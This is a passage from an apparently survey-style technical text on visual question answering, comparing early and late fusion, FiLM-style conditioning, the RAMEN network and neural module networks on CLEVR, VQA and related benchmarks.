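A more detailed code would fix the problem. CLEVR has 96 kinds of object, and a slot for each kind would fit into the 256 numbers that $h$ produces. But "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" also requires positions. If the network records depth in ten steps, early fusion needs 80 slots for this question (eight possible colours of cube at ten depths) and ten more for the cylinder. It can reuse those slots for the next question. With late fusion, the summary must serve every possible question, so this kind of code needs a slot for each of the 96 kinds at each of the ten depths, which is 960 slots, and still more to record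 left and right.

Even in the early version, the classifier does most of the comparison between objects. After four layers of 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 2, each location covers only 31 by 31 pixels of the image, and the 1 × 1 layers do not pass anything between locations. The earlier explanation for FiLM's success with 1 × 1 convolutions, that its pretrained features already covered a large area, therefore does not apply here. Adding the question early more likely helps by reducing the scene to the few facts that the classifier has to compare.

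Copying the question vector to every location can pick out one object much as a FiLM layer does. The first 1 × 1 layer computes $W_x x_k + W_q q + b$, so the question adds the same amount to a channel at every location, and the ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Suppose a channel has the value 2.0 at the cylinder and 0.1 at the cubes. A question about cylinders might add −0.5, which leaves 1.5 at the cylinder and, after the ReLU, zero at the cubes. A question about something else might add −3, which makes the channel zero at both. Perez and colleagues note that this is equivalent to FiLM with every scale fixed at 1. When they trained FiLM with that restriction, it scored 95.9%, almost the same as the plain early network.

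This is an interpretation, since Malinowski and Doersch measured accuracy and did not examine what the sums contained. Their comparison also changes both the timing of fusion and the amount of joint processing, because the question and image pass through four more layers together in the early version. A late-fusion network with four extra layers after the sum would separate the two effects, but they did not report one.

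The example also does not prove that late fusion cannot work. A network does not have to store each fact in a separate slot, and a single number can encode several facts. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves that a sum followed by a second function can represent any continuous function of $M$ numbers that ignores their order, provided the sum has at least $M+1$ dimensions. With fewer than $M$, it cannot represent some of these functions. The requirement is harder to state for image locations, because they are vectors. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes one analysis in which the necessary width grows exponentially with the number and size of the elements, and another in which polynomial growth is enough. CLEVR scenes are simple, with at most ten objects, so 256 numbers might well be enough.

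But these theorems only guarantee that suitable functions exist, and training may never find them. Results on SQOOP, the test of spatial relations by Bahdanau and colleagues, suggest that this is a real obstacle. Their late-fusion network passed the whole grid to the classifier without summing it, so it lost no information to pooling, yet it never learned the task even when training covered every pair of objects. The relation network, which uses early fusion, also failed to learn the task, so early fusion doesn't guarantee success either.

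### Language inside the image encoder

Even in the early-fusion version of the plain network, the image encoder processes the image before the question is introduced. A year earlier, in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017) had let the question influence processing inside the encoder. Most VQA systems of the time kept the question out of the encoder, partly because retraining a large image encoder on VQA data tends to cause overfitting, and partly because researchers assumed that words refer to high-level concepts such as "dog" and have no bearing on edges and textures. De Vries and colleagues doubted this assumption, citing experiments in which hearing a word changed an early brain signal associated with low-level visual features.

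Their method gets round the overfitting problem by changing very little. The image encoder, a ResNet-50 already trained on photographs, has batch normalisation throughout, and each normalised channel $c$ has a learned scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$. De Vries and colleagues froze the whole encoder and trained small networks to compute corrections from the question:

$$\hat\gamma_c = \gamma_c + \Delta\gamma_c(q), \qquad \hat\beta_c = \beta_c + \Delta\beta_c(q)$$

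The corrections start close to zero, so training begins with the original encoder intact. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the encoder's parameters. FiLM later dropped the requirement that the scaling directly follow normalisation.

On the photographs of VQAv1, a network with ordinary attention scored 58.05%. Retraining the encoder's last stage lowered this to 56.91%. Retraining the scales and shifts independently of the question gave 58.98%, and making them depend on the question gave 60.82%. This last gain of 1.84 points is the best measure of what language contributed, because the last two versions adjust the same parameters.

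The encoder has four stages, from simple features to complex ones, and de Vries and colleagues also tried modifying only the later ones. They did this for VQAv1 and for GuessWhat?!, a game in which the network answers yes/no questions about one object in a photograph:

| Stages that the question modifies | VQAv1 accuracy (%) | GuessWhat?! error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.12 | 29.92 |
| 4 | 57.68 | 26.42 |
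| 3 and 4 | 58.29 | 25.24 |
| 2 to 4 | 58.32 | 25.31 |
| All | 58.56 | 25.06 |

They concluded that it is important to modify every stage, but the numbers support this only weakly. The last two stages account for about nine-tenths of the gain on VQAv1 and nearly all of it on GuessWhat?!, and the gain from the first two is small enough that it could be chance. So the question seems to help most after the encoder has found fairly complex features but before the network pools them, which is roughly where Malinowski and Doersch's early version adds it.

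Designers of current systems still disagree about where to fuse the question with the image. *iGVLM* (2026) uses the instruction to adjust every block of a pretrained image encoder, while *AdaLoop* (2026) runs part of the encoder repeatedly, guided by the question. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) finds that layers reserved for vision are valuable but need not come before fusion.

### How far the result reaches

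Researchers used late fusion on photographs for years despite its weaknesses. Malinowski and Doersch conjecture that it survives on biased datasets because a network can get many answers right from patterns in the questions, with little use of the image. They expect early fusion to matter more on less biased datasets, such as CLEVR and VQA-CP.

Some evidence fits the idea that dataset bias reduces the benefit of early fusion. When Shrestha and colleagues removed early fusion from their own network, it lost almost 20 points on CLEVR but only four on VQAv2. De Vries and colleagues gained more from early fusion on GuessWhat?!, where few questions can be answered by common sense alone, than on VQAv1. But CLEVR's questions also involve longer chains of relations, which could equally explain why early fusion matters more there.

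Results on VQA-CP fit the conjecture poorly. In *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention*, which Malinowski and Doersch co-authored, the plain early-fusion network scored 27.96% on the harder version of VQA-CP, and a stacked attention network with position information scored 27.77%. On CLEVR the same two designs were about 20 points apart. Early fusion evidently does little to stop a network from learning answer frequencies that change between training and testing.

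Kornuta, Rajan and colleagues (2019) treated the finding as general. In *Leveraging Medical Visual Question Answering with Supporting Facts*, they cited it as evidence that early fusion significantly improves VQA systems, and looked for a good early-fusion module for radiology images. The original experiment, however, measured only in-distribution accuracy on one synthetic dataset, with a single score for each network. The 37-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the test contained no new combinations of shapes and colours or of phrases.

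This evidence therefore does not show whether early fusion improves systematic generalisation. FiLM fuses early, yet it did much worse when CoGenT swapped the colour palettes of cubes and cylinders. The late-fusion networks are not a useful comparison because they already do poorly on familiar scenes, so their accuracy has little room to fall on new ones. A fair test would compare two networks that do equally well in-distribution and differ only in when they combine the question with the image.

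## RAMEN: reasoning models on natural images and attention models on synthetic ones

Malinowski and Doersch tested early fusion on CLEVR alone, as was normal at the time. Groups that built reasoning modules mostly published results on synthetic images, and groups that worked on photographs mostly ignored CLEVR. Shrestha and colleagues ran five published networks on both kinds of data and found that none did well on all of it. They then designed a sixth, RAMEN (Recurrent Aggregation of Multimodal Embeddings Network), which came second on both CLEVR and VQAv2.

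### Five networks with the same image features

Of the five models, the relation network and MAC came from research on CLEVR, and the other three came from work on photographs. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) presented UpDn, which takes regions from an object detector, uses the question to weight them and combines their weighted average with the question to find the answer. *Learning Conditioned Graph Structures for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Norcliffe-Brown, Vafeias and Parisot, 2018) described QCG (Question-Conditioned Graph), which links regions that seem jointly relevant to the question and updates each region's vector using its neighbours' vectors. BAN, from *Bilinear Attention Networks* (Kim, Jun and Zhang, 2018), computes an attention weight for every pair of a question word and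 an image region, whereas UpDn first compresses the question into one vector.

All six networks received the same image features from an object detector. A detector trained on photographs worked poorly on CLEVR's shapes, so Shrestha and colleagues trained a second one for those. UpDn, QCG and BAN already took regions as input, but MAC and the relation network needed changes. In MAC, a linear projection of the regions replaced the first convolutions. The relation network lost all its convolutional layers and compared the regions directly. This also reduced the computation it needed, because 36 regions form 1,296 ordered pairs and CLEVR's 15 regions form 225, compared with 4,096 for the original grid.

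Shrestha and colleagues trained each network from scratch on most datasets, reusing the architecture but not the trained weights. The exceptions were CoGenT's Condition B, where they tested networks trained on Condition A, and CLEVR-Humans, where they tested networks trained on CLEVR.

### How RAMEN works

RAMEN has no attention and no reasoning cells. If $r_i$ is the vector for region $i$, $q$ is the question vector and square brackets mean placing vectors end to end, it computes

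$$c_i = \mathrm{BatchNorm}([r_i;\, q]), \qquad b_i = F(c_i), \qquad a = A([b_1;\, q], \ldots, [b_N;\, q])$$

and a classifier turns $a$ into an answer. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the steps could work like this:

1. **Early fusion.** Each region has 2,048 numbers for its appearance and 512 for its position. RAMEN attaches the 1,024 numbers of the question vector to every region and normalises the result.
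2. **Shared projection.** $F$ is a network of four layers that processes every region separately with the same weights. It could keep the colour and depth of each cube and the depth of the cylinder, and discard everything else.
3. **Recurrent aggregation.** RAMEN attaches the question again, and a recurrent network, $A$, takes in the regions one after another. Once it has the cylinder's depth, it can check whether each cube that follows is further back and store the colour of the one that is. It goes through the list in both directions, so a cube that comes before the cylinder in one pass comes after it in the other.

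Regions interact only in the last step. The first two steps are close to Malinowski and Doersch's plain early-fusion network, but use detected regions instead of grid cells. The main addition is the recurrent network, which replaces the sum in their network.

Shrestha and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured the accuracy, in per cent:

| Version of RAMEN | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
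| Complete | 96.92 | 65.96 |
| Without early fusion | 77.48 | 61.81 |
| Without late fusion | 96.63 | 65.64 |
| Average in place of the recurrent network | 92.45 | 63.01 |

Early fusion clearly matters most, whereas attaching the question a second time made almost no difference. The drop on CLEVR without early fusion is about half the 37.5 points that Malinowski and Doersch measured, probably because fusion in this version is not fully late. The question still enters before the recurrent network combines the regions, so it can influence what the network retains. Each region also tends to contain one whole object, which a grid cell often does not.

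Averaging the regions instead of using the recurrent network lowered accuracy by four points on CLEVR and three on VQAv2. Even so, the network that averaged question-dependent descriptions of objects answered 92% of CLEVR's questions correctly. All of these figures are in-distribution accuracies. Shrestha and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on CoGenT, so it is unknown whether early fusion narrows RAMEN's generalisation gap or just raises its accuracy everywhere.

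### Results on CLEVR and on photographs

| | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.00 | 54.35 |
| Relation network | 95.97 | 60.96 |
| BAN | 90.79 | 67.39 |
| UpDn | 80.04 | 64.55 |
| QCG | 46.73 | 57.08 |
| RAMEN | 96.92 | 65.96 |

MAC was the best network on CLEVR but the worst on VQAv2, while BAN was the best on VQAv2 and fourth on CLEVR. RAMEN was within 1.5 percentage points of the best network on both, and it had the highest average over all the datasets, at 71.0%, compared with 69.0% for BAN and 66.1% for MAC.

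The divide looks smaller when the results are split by question type. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that BAN has limited ability to reason compositionally, yet it scored 98.4% on CLEVR questions that compare two objects' attributes, less than a percentage point behind MAC. It lost the most ground on questions about number, scoring 86.5% on counting and 72.4% on whether two counts are equal. It also did worse at naming one object's attribute (90.6%) than at comparing two, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a network that could not relate objects.

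MAC's weakness on photographs also depends on the dataset. On TDIUC, which consists of questions about photographs sorted into twelve types, MAC answered 82.5% correctly and UpDn 82.9%, a negligible difference. With every type given equal weight, MAC trailed by 2.4 points, compared with ten on VQAv2. The gap may be larger on VQAv2 because MAC lacked the regions' positions there. The paper lists TDIUC and the CLEVR datasets, but not VQAv2, as those for which it added positions to the shared features. Without them, a network designed to follow relations such as "left of" has little information for judging those relations.

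### New combinations

On CoGenT, each network trained on Condition A and then answered questions about scenes in which cubes and cylinders had swapped palettes:

| | Condition A | Condition B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.04 | 90.41 | 7.63 |
| Relation network | 96.45 | 84.68 | 11.77 |
| BAN | 92.50 | 79.48 | 13.02 |
| UpDn | 82.47 | 72.22 | 10.25 |
| QCG | 59.63 | 53.45 | 6.18 |
| RAMEN | 96.74 | 89.07 | 7.67 |

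QCG's gap is small mainly because its accuracy was already low on the familiar palettes. Comparing RAMEN with the relation network is more informative. Both join the question to each region at the start, and they scored within 0.3 points of each other on the familiar palettes, but their gaps differ by four points. Early fusion alone therefore does not determine how well a network generalises to new pairs of colour and shape. MAC processes the question in steps and RAMEN does not, yet their gaps are nearly equal. That counts against the idea that a multi-step design is needed here, although each figure comes from one training run.

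All of these gaps are much smaller than FiLM's, which was about 23 points in the original paper. Detected regions may help by separating each object from its surroundings. Another possible explanation is that the detector had already seen the withheld combinations. Shrestha and colleagues trained the CLEVR detector to classify objects, but they do not say whether its training scenes included those combinations. If the scenes did, the detector had already learned from cyan cubes before any of the six networks began training, which would make the test easier than it was for FiLM.

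CVQA is a similar test with photographs. It rearranges VQAv1 so that, for instance, green plates and red lights occur in training and red plates and green lights in the test. Shrestha and colleagues write that MAC had the largest drop between VQAv1 and CVQA, and suggest that its reasoning cells could not combine real-world concepts. But in their own results MAC fell by 3.1 points, from 54.08% to 50.99%, while BAN fell by 5.6, from 62.98% to 57.36%. Only RAMEN had a smaller drop than MAC, and the difference was a few hundredths of a point. The drops are a rough measure because CVQA has fewer training questions and a shorter list of possible answers.

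### What VQA-CP can show

On VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and test, BAN scored 39.31%, RAMEN 39.21%, QCG 38.32%, UpDn 38.01%, MAC 31.96% and the relation network 26.70%. Shrestha and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that all six rely on superficial correlations. Kafle and colleagues provided direct evidence of this for BAN, whose answers to "How many" questions were even more concentrated on the common training answers than the training data were.

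A year later, all three of RAMEN's designers helped write *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), which criticised how researchers were using this benchmark. The paper called this use an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It demonstrated the problem with a program that does not use the image. For each question opening, the program counts how often each answer occurs in the training data, inverts the frequencies and guesses at random in the inverted proportions. If "yes" was right nine times in ten for some opening, the program answers "no" nine times in ten.

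This guesser scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions with numerical answers, better than any published method in the comparison. It got almost nothing else right, so its overall score was 31.81%, level with MAC and five points above the relation network. On questions held out from the training data, its yes/no accuracy fell to 55%, so it had not learned anything useful about images.

None of the six networks in the RAMEN study used such a trick, so their scores are not inflated in this way, but they are still hard to compare. Teney and colleagues trained a network of the UpDn type on VQA-CP and tested it on both held-out training questions and the official test. Between the two, its accuracy fell from 79% to 43% on yes/no questions, but only from 56% to 44% on questions with other, non-numerical answers. A network's overall score therefore depends heavily on how strongly it is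 biased towards "yes" or "no", and Shrestha and colleagues published only overall scores. MAC scored seven points below BAN on VQA-CP, which could reflect a stronger bias of this kind or a weakness on photographs, since MAC was also 13 points behind on VQAv2.

Teney and colleagues recommend analysing only the questions that are hard to guess, and testing the same trained network on both familiar and shifted data. The CoGenT figures come from the second kind of test, so they are better evidence about generalisation than the VQA-CP scores.

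### Were the specialised designs over-engineered?

Shrestha and colleagues believe that some leading designs are probably over-engineered to exploit biases in the datasets they were first tested on. Their best evidence is RAMEN, which lacks the specialised components of BAN and MAC but came within 1.5 points of each on that model's original dataset. This suggests that those components contribute little to the score.

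This does not show that the machinery exploits biases, since MAC had one of the smallest gaps on CoGenT, where relying on a learned link between colour and shape lowers accuracy. Each design may instead suit the questions it was made for. *GQA* (2019), by MAC's designers, Hudson and Manning, introduced a dataset of reasoning questions about photographs. It reports that 52% of the questions in that dataset are compositional, compared with only 3% in VQAv2. A network built to follow long chains of relations therefore has little opportunity to do so on VQAv2.

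The larger problem is that some of the five networks may not have had a fair trial. Other papers report higher accuracy for four of them on VQA photographs:

| | In the RAMEN study | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.55 | 65.32 |
| BAN | 67.39 | 69.52 |
| QCG | 57.08 | 66.18 |
| MAC | 54.35 | 68.3 |

The differences for UpDn and BAN are easy to accept. Kim and colleagues, who list both of the higher figures, gave BAN extra training data and up to 100 regions per image. The difference for QCG is harder to explain, because Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues also used 36 regions from the same kind of detector and scored nine points higher. On CLEVR, QCG scored 46.7%, the same as a network that receives only the question. Since it gained nothing from the image, it most likely failed to train, and the result is weak evidence about its design.

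MAC's 14-point difference matters most, because it is the main evidence that reasoning networks fail on photographs. The changed input layer is an unlikely cause, since MAC still scored 98.0% on CLEVR after the change, close to its original 98.9%, and the version in *GQA* also took its features from an object detector. Tuning is a more plausible cause, because Hudson and Manning knew their own network well. Hudson and Manning's version of UpDn scored 67% on VQA, slightly below MAC, whereas Shrestha and colleagues found MAC ten points behind UpDn. On GQA, MAC scored 54.1% and UpDn 49.7%.

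Hudson and Manning also tested models trained on one dataset on another without further training, which the RAMEN study did not do between photographs and synthetic scenes. MAC trained on GQA answered 52.1% of VQA's questions correctly. MAC trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA, slightly less than a network trained on GQA without the images. Both datasets consist of photographs, so even a change in the style of question was enough to undo much of what the network had learned.

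RAMEN's scores also vary between laboratories. In *Improved RAMEN*, Gamage and Lim (2021) tried adding or multiplying the question and image vectors instead of joining them end to end, and attaching the question on both sides of each region. They also replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer, which processes all the regions at once through attention. Their best version raised the average over nine tests from 68.05% to 68.76%. Most of the Transformer versions did far worse, partly because they had not finished training. When Gamage and Lim retrained the original RAMEN, it scored 62.16% on VQAv2, 3.8 points below the published figure. That gap is larger than the 0.71-point average gain from their best version, so the small differences in the RAMEN study also deserve caution.

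*Language-Conditioned Graph Networks for Relational Reasoning* (2019) tests more cleanly whether a module built for relational reasoning helps on photographs. It starts with a simple network that applies attention once, then adds a module that passes information between objects over several rounds, guided by the question. The module raised accuracy from 72.6% to 97.9% on CLEVR's synthetic images, but only from 54.4% to 56.1% on GQA's photographs. The simple network also scored about the same as MAC on GQA (54.1%), so MAC's lead over UpDn there may again be partly due to tuning.

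The same paper suggests why the benefit is so small. On GQA's validation questions, the simple network scored 62.0% with detected regions and 87.0% with a correct list of objects and their attributes. The relational module added 1.9 points in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Better recognition raised accuracy by 25 points, so on photographs, detection errors hurt these networks' accuracy far more than the lack of a reasoning module did.

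## Neural module networks: a network assembled for each question

A neural module network (NMN) has a different structure for each question, whereas the networks compared so far perform the same operations in the same order every time. It consists of small trainable networks, called modules, each meant for one step, such as finding cubes or counting, and the question determines their layout. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). They pointed out that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?", so a network that has learned to find dogs for one question should be able to do so for others.

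### Layouts from a grammatical parse

Andreas and colleagues derived each layout by running the question through the Stanford parser, an existing tool that works out which words depend on which. Hand-written rules then simplified the result, so that "What color is the truck?" became `color(truck)`. In the network for this question, a module called `attend[truck]` produces a map with high values where the image seems to contain a truck. It passes the map to `classify[color]`, which uses the map and the image to choose a colour. The other three types of module are `re-attend`, which changes a map, for example by moving the high values upwards for "above"; `combine`, which merges two maps; and `measure`, which turns a map into an answer such as "yes" without using the image.

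The module `attend[truck]` has the same weights in every question about trucks. Training adjusts these weights, along with those of all the other modules, to make the final answers correct, and nobody programs the module to find trucks. It will probably learn to find them if it has to help identify a truck's colour in one question and its location in another, but training does not measure whether it does.

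The design worked well on SHAPES, a set of yes/no questions about coloured shapes on a small grid. It scored 90.6%, compared with 65.3% for a network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. On the photographs of VQAv1, the modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network that never received the image. Adding an ordinary question encoder raised the score to 54.8%. The encoder restored details that the rules discard, such as the difference between "what is flying?" and "what are flying?", where the expected answers are "kite" and "kites". Agrawal and colleagues later suspected that this encoder was learning answer frequencies.

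The parser was another weak point, reducing "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to `be(people, likely)`. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to choose among several layouts proposed by the parser, but that helps only if one of them is right. The parsing rules failed when Johnson and colleagues tried this version on CLEVR's long questions.

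### One question, module by module

In 2017 two groups replaced the parser with a program generator, a network that learns to translate questions into programs. Hu, Andreas and colleagues published *Learning to Reason*, and Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, a group that included CLEVR's designers, published *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*.

Take the question "How many cubes are left of the red ball?" and a scene with six objects. A blue cube, a grey cube and a green cylinder are to the left of a red ball, and a brown cube and a blue ball are to its right. CLEVR treats "ball" as a synonym for "sphere", so the program is

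`count(filter_shape(cube, relate(left, unique(filter_color(red, filter_shape(sphere, scene()))))))`

Hu and colleagues' system can express this with four modules, `count(filter(relocate(find())))`. An attention map passes from each module to the next, with one number for each cell of a 15 by 10 grid. The first three modules also receive the image features and a text vector, which is a weighted average of the question's word vectors. The program generator chooses different weights for each module. If training goes as intended, the steps are:

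1. `find` receives a text vector dominated by "red" and "ball". It multiplies the image features by this vector, and a convolution turns the result into a map that is high at the red ball.
2. `relocate` averages the image features under that map. The features include each cell's coordinates, so the average records where the ball is. The module combines this with the text vector for "left" and the features of every cell to produce a map that is high at the two cubes and the cylinder on the left.
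3. `filter` runs `find` again for "cubes", then takes the smaller of the two maps' values in each cell. The cylinder might have 0.9 for "left" but 0.1 for "cube", so it drops to 0.1. The brown cube drops out because it is on the wrong side. Only the blue and grey cubes remain high.
4. `count` applies one layer of weights to the map and gives a score to each possible answer. "2" should score highest.

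Johnson and colleagues' system has a separate module for every function in the program, including one for `filter_color[red]` and another for `filter_color[blue]`. Each module outputs a full grid of image features, with 128 numbers for each of 196 cells, or 25,088 in all. Even `count` outputs such a grid, and a classifier turns it into the answer. Because all the modules use the same format, any of them can follow any other, and nobody has to design each one by hand. But so much information can pass between modules that it is hard to tell what each one does. *Transparency by Design* (2018) went back to passing only attention maps, aiming to let people inspect the steps without losing accuracy.

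### Find and Residual modules

The systems also differ in parametrization, which is how the question's words determine what each module does. In the original design, `attend[truck]` and `attend[dog]` have separate weights, whereas Hu and colleagues' `find` has one set of weights, which the text vector adjusts. When Hu and colleagues gave both designs the same layouts on CLEVR, the original modules scored 72.1% and theirs scored 78.9%. They attribute the difference to the new parametrization.

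For SQOOP, Bahdanau and colleagues adapted the two approaches into module types with the same inputs and outputs, which they called Find and Residual. In both, $s^0$ and $s^1$ are the module's inputs, which may be image features or the outputs of other modules. Square brackets join them, $*$ is a convolution, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by one number. A Find module computes

$$f_{\text{Find}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 * (\gamma_w \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 * [s^0; s^1] + b_2)) + b_1\big)$$

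Only $\gamma_w$, the vector for the word $w$, changes from one word to another. The modules for "cube" and "ball" apply the same filters, but each word's vector strengthens or suppresses channels between the two convolutions, much as FiLM's scales do. Unlike Hu and colleagues' `find`, this version outputs a full grid of features.

A Residual module computes

$$\tilde{s} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_3^w * [s^0; s^1] + b_3^w)$$
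$$f_{\text{Residual}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tilde{s} + W_1^w * \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2^w * \tilde{s} + b_2^w) + b_1^w\big)$$

The first line merges the two inputs and the second adds a correction to the result. The superscript $w$ on every weight and bias shows that each word has its own. With 128 channels and the filter sizes that Johnson and colleagues used, each word has about 328,000 parameters of its own in a Residual module, compared with 128 in Find. A Residual module can learn a completely different operation for each word, but questions about cubes do nothing to train the module for "ball". Find shares what it learns across words, but every step it performs is a variation on one operation.

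### Training the program generator

Ordinary training measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This works for the modules but not for the generator that chooses the program. A small change in the generator's weights usually leaves the program the same and occasionally switches it to another, so the error does not change gradually with those weights.

Both groups used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, to get round this. The generator assigns probabilities to programs, samples one and runs it. If the final answer is correct, training makes that program more likely for that question. The update follows

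$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid q)\big]$$

where $z$ is the program, $q$ the question, $\theta$ the generator's weights and $r$ the reward, which is higher for a better answer. Subtracting $b$, a running average of past rewards, makes the updates less noisy.

The reward depends only on the answer, so a wrong program can earn it. In the example scene, a program that counts all the balls also returns 2. Johnson and colleagues explain that a worse problem arises at the start of training, when the generator has to find the right program before the modules have learned their functions, and the modules have to learn those functions from programs that may not match the question.

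Hu and colleagues first trained their network without any programs. It reached 96.2% accuracy on SHAPES but 69.0% on CLEVR, where it did no better than chance at comparing two objects' attributes. They then trained the generator to imitate layouts derived from CLEVR's ground-truth programs, which gave 78.9%. Continuing with REINFORCE raised this to 83.7%. REINFORCE raised accuracy at comparing colours from 52.5% to 82.8%, so the initial layouts were not the best ones for the network's modules.

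Johnson and colleagues first trained the generator on a limited number of ground-truth programs, then froze it and trained the modules on all the questions using its predicted programs, and finally trained both together with REINFORCE. Training with 18,000 ground-truth programs worked almost as well as training with all 700,000. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so the generator could not have memorised them all from 18,000 examples.

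| | Ground-truth programs | CLEVR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | none | 69.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | about 700,000 | 83.7 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | 88.6 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | 95.4 |
| Johnson and colleagues | about 700,000 | 96.9 |

Another way to avoid the problem is to make the layout continuous. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) describes a network that runs every module at each step and averages their outputs with weights that depend on the question. Ordinary training can then adjust those weights. But Bahdanau and colleagues note that such networks, when trained from scratch, did substantially worse than the best CLEVR systems.

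### Running the program as ordinary code

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, kept the program generator but replaced the trainable modules with Python functions. Their system, NS-VQA, turns the image into a list of objects. One network outlines each object and identifies its shape, size, colour and material, and another estimates its position. The program then runs on this list one function at a time, as in the CLEVR paper's example. For the question about the red ball, `count` receives a list of two cubes and returns 2. If a function receives the wrong type of input, such as a number instead of a list, the system guesses an answer at random.

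NS-VQA scored 99.8% on CLEVR's validation questions after training on 270 ground-truth programs and then with REINFORCE on all the question-answer pairs. It needed far fewer programs than Johnson and colleagues' system, most likely because its functions work from the start, so a correct program earns its reward unless the object list contains an error. The 270 programs also included three from each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, so the generator had an example of every program structure in the test. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with two programs per template and to 74.4% with one.

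Yi and colleagues also checked the programs and found that Johnson and colleagues' generator, trained with 9,000 ground-truth programs, recovered only about half of the correct ones, although the system answered 88.6% of questions correctly. Some mismatches may be harmless, because different programs can mean the same thing, but Yi and colleagues found cases where a long, wrong program led to the right answer.

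NS-VQA also needs more supervision than its small number of programs. To train the part that processes images, Yi and colleagues used CLEVR's own software to render 4,000 scenes with every object's outline, attributes and coordinates. The functions also contain CLEVR's rules, such as what "behind" means. NS-VQA is therefore close to the hand-built system that the CLEVR paper warned about. Its 99.8% accuracy shows that CLEVR is nearly solvable once a system can recognise the objects and translate the questions, but it is weak evidence about whether a network can learn to reason.

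Because NS-VQA keeps vision separate from reasoning, its failures are easier to trace. On CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders swap colour palettes, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, a larger drop than FiLM's. This happened because the image network had learned to identify shapes partly by colour. When Yi and colleagues used greyscale images to identify shapes, the system scored 98.4% on the swapped palettes without training on them. It scored 99.7% with an image network trained on ordinary CLEVR scenes, which include all the combinations of shape and colour. The system's dependence on its image network makes the doubt about the object detector in the RAMEN study more serious.

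*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) made this approach less rigid. Its system still runs programs with fixed functions, but represents a set of objects by assigning each object a probability of membership, so it does not have to decide early whether an ambiguous object is a cube.

### The cost of naming the steps

All these systems need someone to decide in advance which steps a question might require. The question "What color is the object with a unique shape?" uses only familiar words and ideas, but Johnson and colleagues' system has no module for identifying a unique shape. They suggest adding loops, so that a program could go through the shapes and count the objects of each shape, but they consider learning such programs with little supervision an open problem.

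The same limitation affected results on the crowdworkers' questions in CLEVR-Humans. Johnson and colleagues' system improved from 54.0% to 66.6% accuracy after further training of the program generator alone. It learned to translate new words such as "box" into existing modules, but often failed when no combination of modules came close to the question's meaning. MAC, which isn't restricted to a list of steps, did much better after further training, though its whole network could adapt.

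Moving to a new kind of image takes more work. Yi and colleagues adapted NS-VQA to scenes from the video game Minecraft, where it reached 87.3% with 500 programs. They had to render 10,000 new scenes, define a new object description that included the direction each object faces, and write new questions and programs. For photographs, nobody can list all the objects, attributes and relations that people might ask about. Some later systems have a language model write the program, which removes part of this work.

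### Can modules work in new combinations?

The main attraction of modules is that a network could learn each one once and then combine them in ways that never occurred in training. Andreas and colleagues tested this on SHAPES by training without any questions that needed six modules. The network still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 85.2% when training included them. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because SHAPES has only 244 different questions, and always giving the more common answer scores 62% on the longest ones.

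In a similar test on CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues trained their system only on questions with short programs. It scored 95.9% on new short questions but 55.3% on long ones, where a network with attention and no modules scored 64.3%. The program generator had learned to output short programs, which often referred to the right objects but left out steps. The parser in the SHAPES experiment could not develop this bias because it did not learn from the questions.

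Johnson and colleagues then trained the generator further on questions of both lengths, without ground-truth programs and without changing the modules. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%. The modules could therefore handle many programs longer than those they had been trained on, and the generator caused at least 22 points of the original failure.

Recombination also requires each module to do only its own job. Johnson and colleagues thought theirs did because, in selected examples, swapping one module for another, such as "left" for "right", changed the answer and the relevant part of the image as expected. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* using NLVR2, a dataset in which a system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. They supplied the correct programs, and for 536 examples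 people marked the objects that each module should have found.

The modules often did not do what their names suggested. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers. In one network, `find[dogs]` missed a dog because `find` was doing part of the job of `filter[black]`, yet the network still correctly answered "false". Such a module may give right answers in familiar programs but wrong ones in a new program that needs all the dogs.

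One cause is that a module may receive information about the rest of the question. Hu and colleagues noticed a `find` module that used the word "right" as well as "metallic red thing". They saw this as an advantage, because a later step would search to the right of the object, so `find` could concentrate on the left half of the image. But it also makes the module's output depend on later steps, so the module is less reusable.

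Another cause is a module that can do too much. If `count` has access to the image features, it can do some of the finding and filtering itself, so training does little to teach the earlier modules their own tasks. Subramanian and colleagues gave `count` only the probabilities for each region and the overlap between regions, and first trained `find` and `filter` on photographs with labelled objects. These changes brought the modules much closer to their intended functions, with little loss of accuracy.

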